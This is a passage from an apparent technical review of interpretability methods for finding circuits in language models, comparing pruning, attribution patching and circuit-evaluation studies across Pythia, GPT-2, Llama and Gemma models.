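The savings in computation are clearer. The search took just under six minutes and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. A gradient-based method called edge attribution patching (EAP) took only 21 seconds but used 73 GB, because it loaded all the data at once. The new method also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU, where it kept 92 of 1,024 heads for the names task and 56 for the pronouns task.

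A search over several levels can still return a coarse circuit. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the circuit for years keeps all 25 heads in each of four layers and none elsewhere. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is highly localised. But the search pruned almost nothing inside those four attention blocks, whereas in GPT-2 small it kept only nine heads across five layers. Many of the 100 heads kept in GPT-2 XL may contribute nothing, and a second search restricted to those four layers could check this.

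### Blocks whose parts cancel

A strict top-down search, like sequential bifurcation, drops any block without an effect and never tests the components inside it. Training all the masks at once can avoid this mistake, but isn't guaranteed to.

Suppose a block contains two neurons. With clean instead of corrupted input, p raises the logit difference by 3 and q lowers it by 3. If the block's mask is M and its effect on the logits is linear, the block contributes

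M · (3m_p − 3m_q).

With both neuron masks at 1, the block contributes 0 whatever M is, so a top-down search discards it. In joint training, the task loss pushes m_q down, and once m_q reaches 0.5, the block contributes 1.5M and is worth keeping. But the size penalty pushes M down from the start, and the task loss affects each neuron's mask only in proportion to M. If M gets close to 0 first, almost nothing but the penalty affects the neuron masks, and joint training loses p too.

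The faithfulness loss discourages keeping p without q. The full model's output includes both +3 and −3, so dropping only q makes the circuit's output differ from the model's, while dropping both leaves the output unchanged and makes the circuit smaller. Discarding the whole block is then correct if the aim is to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the output, but not if the aim is to find every component with an effect. If p and q cancel only on average, dropping both does raise the faithfulness loss, because the loss compares predictions prompt by prompt.

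The search that produced the names circuit may have removed components that oppose the right answer. The circuit leaves out the whole attention block in layer 11, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found two backup name movers and the negative name mover 11.10. The circuit's logit difference is 5.01, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning's circuit and 3.56 for the intact model on Wang, Variengien and colleagues' sentences. Removing opposing components would produce this pattern, although other changes could too.

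Haider and colleagues did not compare joint training with a top-down search, or test joint training on a block known to contain opposing parts. Layer 16 of Laya, where heads pull in both directions, would be a good test. It would also help to count the neurons that the final rule switched off even though their masks were on, to show how often the levels disagreed.

### Keeping components or keeping connections

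Node masks identify the parts of a circuit but not which parts exchange information. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that this matters when researchers test a circuit. They distinguish two tests:

- An edge-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected.
- A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection.

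The source-level test thus groups all of a component's outgoing connections into one unit. Suppose a component can pass information through either of two later components, and either route is enough. One search keeps the first route and another keeps the second. The source-level test restores both routes in both circuits, so it gives no way to distinguish the circuits. The edge-level test runs each circuit with only its own route.

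Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. They kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the predictions.

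The circuits look specialised by word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band share 38.5 percent of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands share 36.6 percent. The gap is small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words are also slightly bigger.

Swapping the circuits between bands suggests that they do the same job. In the largest model, average accuracy was 88 percent on a circuit's own band and 86 percent on the others, and the gap was at most about three percentage points in any model. Repeated searches on the same band also found very different circuits with similar accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization" and suggest that the model has several workable routes, so small differences in the data determine which one the search keeps.

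The connections that all five conditions share reach an accuracy of only 12 to 62 percent by themselves, depending on the model. The source-level test keeps all the outgoing connections of the same components, which raises accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A researcher using that test would conclude that the shared core accounts for nearly all of the accuracy, and would miss that it needs further connections, which can differ from one circuit to another.

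When the researchers added the connections found in only one band to the shared core, accuracy rose almost as much on other bands as on that band. This result is harder to interpret because, in all five models, the rise on the circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit, to two decimal places. Either these connections can replace everything else outside the core, or the test also included connections that several bands share, which would make the rise on other bands less surprising. The swaps of complete circuits do not have this problem.

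Swapping also worked better in one direction. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1 percent on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. Results from a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, support this explanation, because there the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

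To check that swapping can detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 79 percent for the same rule. The method can detect a clear separation, but it could miss a subtler one in a pretrained model. ACDC also makes one decision per connection for all positions in the text, so it would miss bands that use the same connection at different positions.

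### Stable heads and specific neurons

In these copying circuits, changing the inputs altered the connections but hardly affected what the circuits did. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked how circuits vary between prompts and between tasks. They compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs with circuits made of single MLP neurons in the same models. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters.

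For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 percent of units with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of the prompts. They then measured two properties:

- Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

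The table gives medians for consistency and averages for specificity. EAP-IG and RelP are two gradient-based ways to estimate effects.

| Units | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity, EAP-IG | Specificity, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

At each level, ablating a task's circuit does more damage, for most tasks, than ablating a random set of units of the same size and type. Nearly all the other results differ between levels. A circuit of heads and MLPs is much the same from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. A circuit of neurons is specific to its task but includes only a very small share of the neurons the search finds on any one prompt.

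Grouping alone could produce much of this contrast. If two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP, their circuits are identical at the level of MLPs but share no neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 units that belonged to all six tasks' circuits were MLPs. Similarly, if each prompt in a task uses different neurons in one MLP, the MLP appears in every prompt's circuit but each neuron appears in only a few.

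The comparison between the levels is also less direct because the neuron circuits are a much smaller share of the model. At a consistency of 3.9 percent, a neuron circuit contains 0.4 to 0.8 percent of all neurons, while a typical circuit of heads and MLPs contains about 9 percent or more of those units. Removing that much, including whole MLPs, may damage any task. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros, but ablating equal shares of the model at both levels would be a better check.

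The neuron level also leaves out attention heads, which probably explains why the name task is the one clear exception to its specificity. Ablating the neuron circuit for that task did not change accuracy on it, as one would expect if heads perform most of the computation. At the level of heads and MLPs, the exception is addition. Ablating the units that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks, so some coarse units can be specific to a task.

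In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did not combine the strengths of the two levels.

The circuits also depended on the method used to estimate effects. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLPs from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A difference between published circuits may therefore reflect the method more than the task.

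### Separate scores for each level

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a software library that also works at two levels but scores each one separately. Unlike the nested masks, it does not force the levels to agree, so it can keep a neuron even when the coarser search drops the MLP that contains it.

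Seth and colleagues searched for circuits at both levels on the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the top 70 percent of units each time. They tested each circuit by replacing the outputs of everything outside it with either their values on a corrupted sentence (patching) or zero (ablation). A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the corrupted sentence.

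| Method | Units | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| EAP-IG | Neurons | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| EAP | Heads and MLPs | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| EAP | Neurons | 0.893 | −0.350 |

With EAP-IG, the levels agree perfectly under patching, but this is weak evidence because the circuits contain 70 percent of the units. The levels differ more under ablation. The neuron circuit from EAP, the simpler method, scored the wrong name above the right one when everything else was set to zero. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

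"Neuron" is also used unusually here, apparently to include the output channels of attention heads. The total of 1,179,648 neurons matches 2,048 output channels for each of the 512 heads plus 8,192 hidden neurons for each of the 16 MLPs. About 89 percent of the units are therefore attention-head channels, which Li and Subramani's neuron circuits exclude, so the two studies' neuron-level results are not directly comparable.

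The searches at the two levels may have selected different parts of the model even though their patching scores are equal. EAP estimates the effect of a connection by multiplying the change in each activation between the clean and corrupted sentences by a gradient, then adding up the products. Large positive and negative products can cancel, so a head can score low even if some of its channels score high. Counting the high-scoring channels inside low-scoring heads would show how often this happens, and would need no further ablations.
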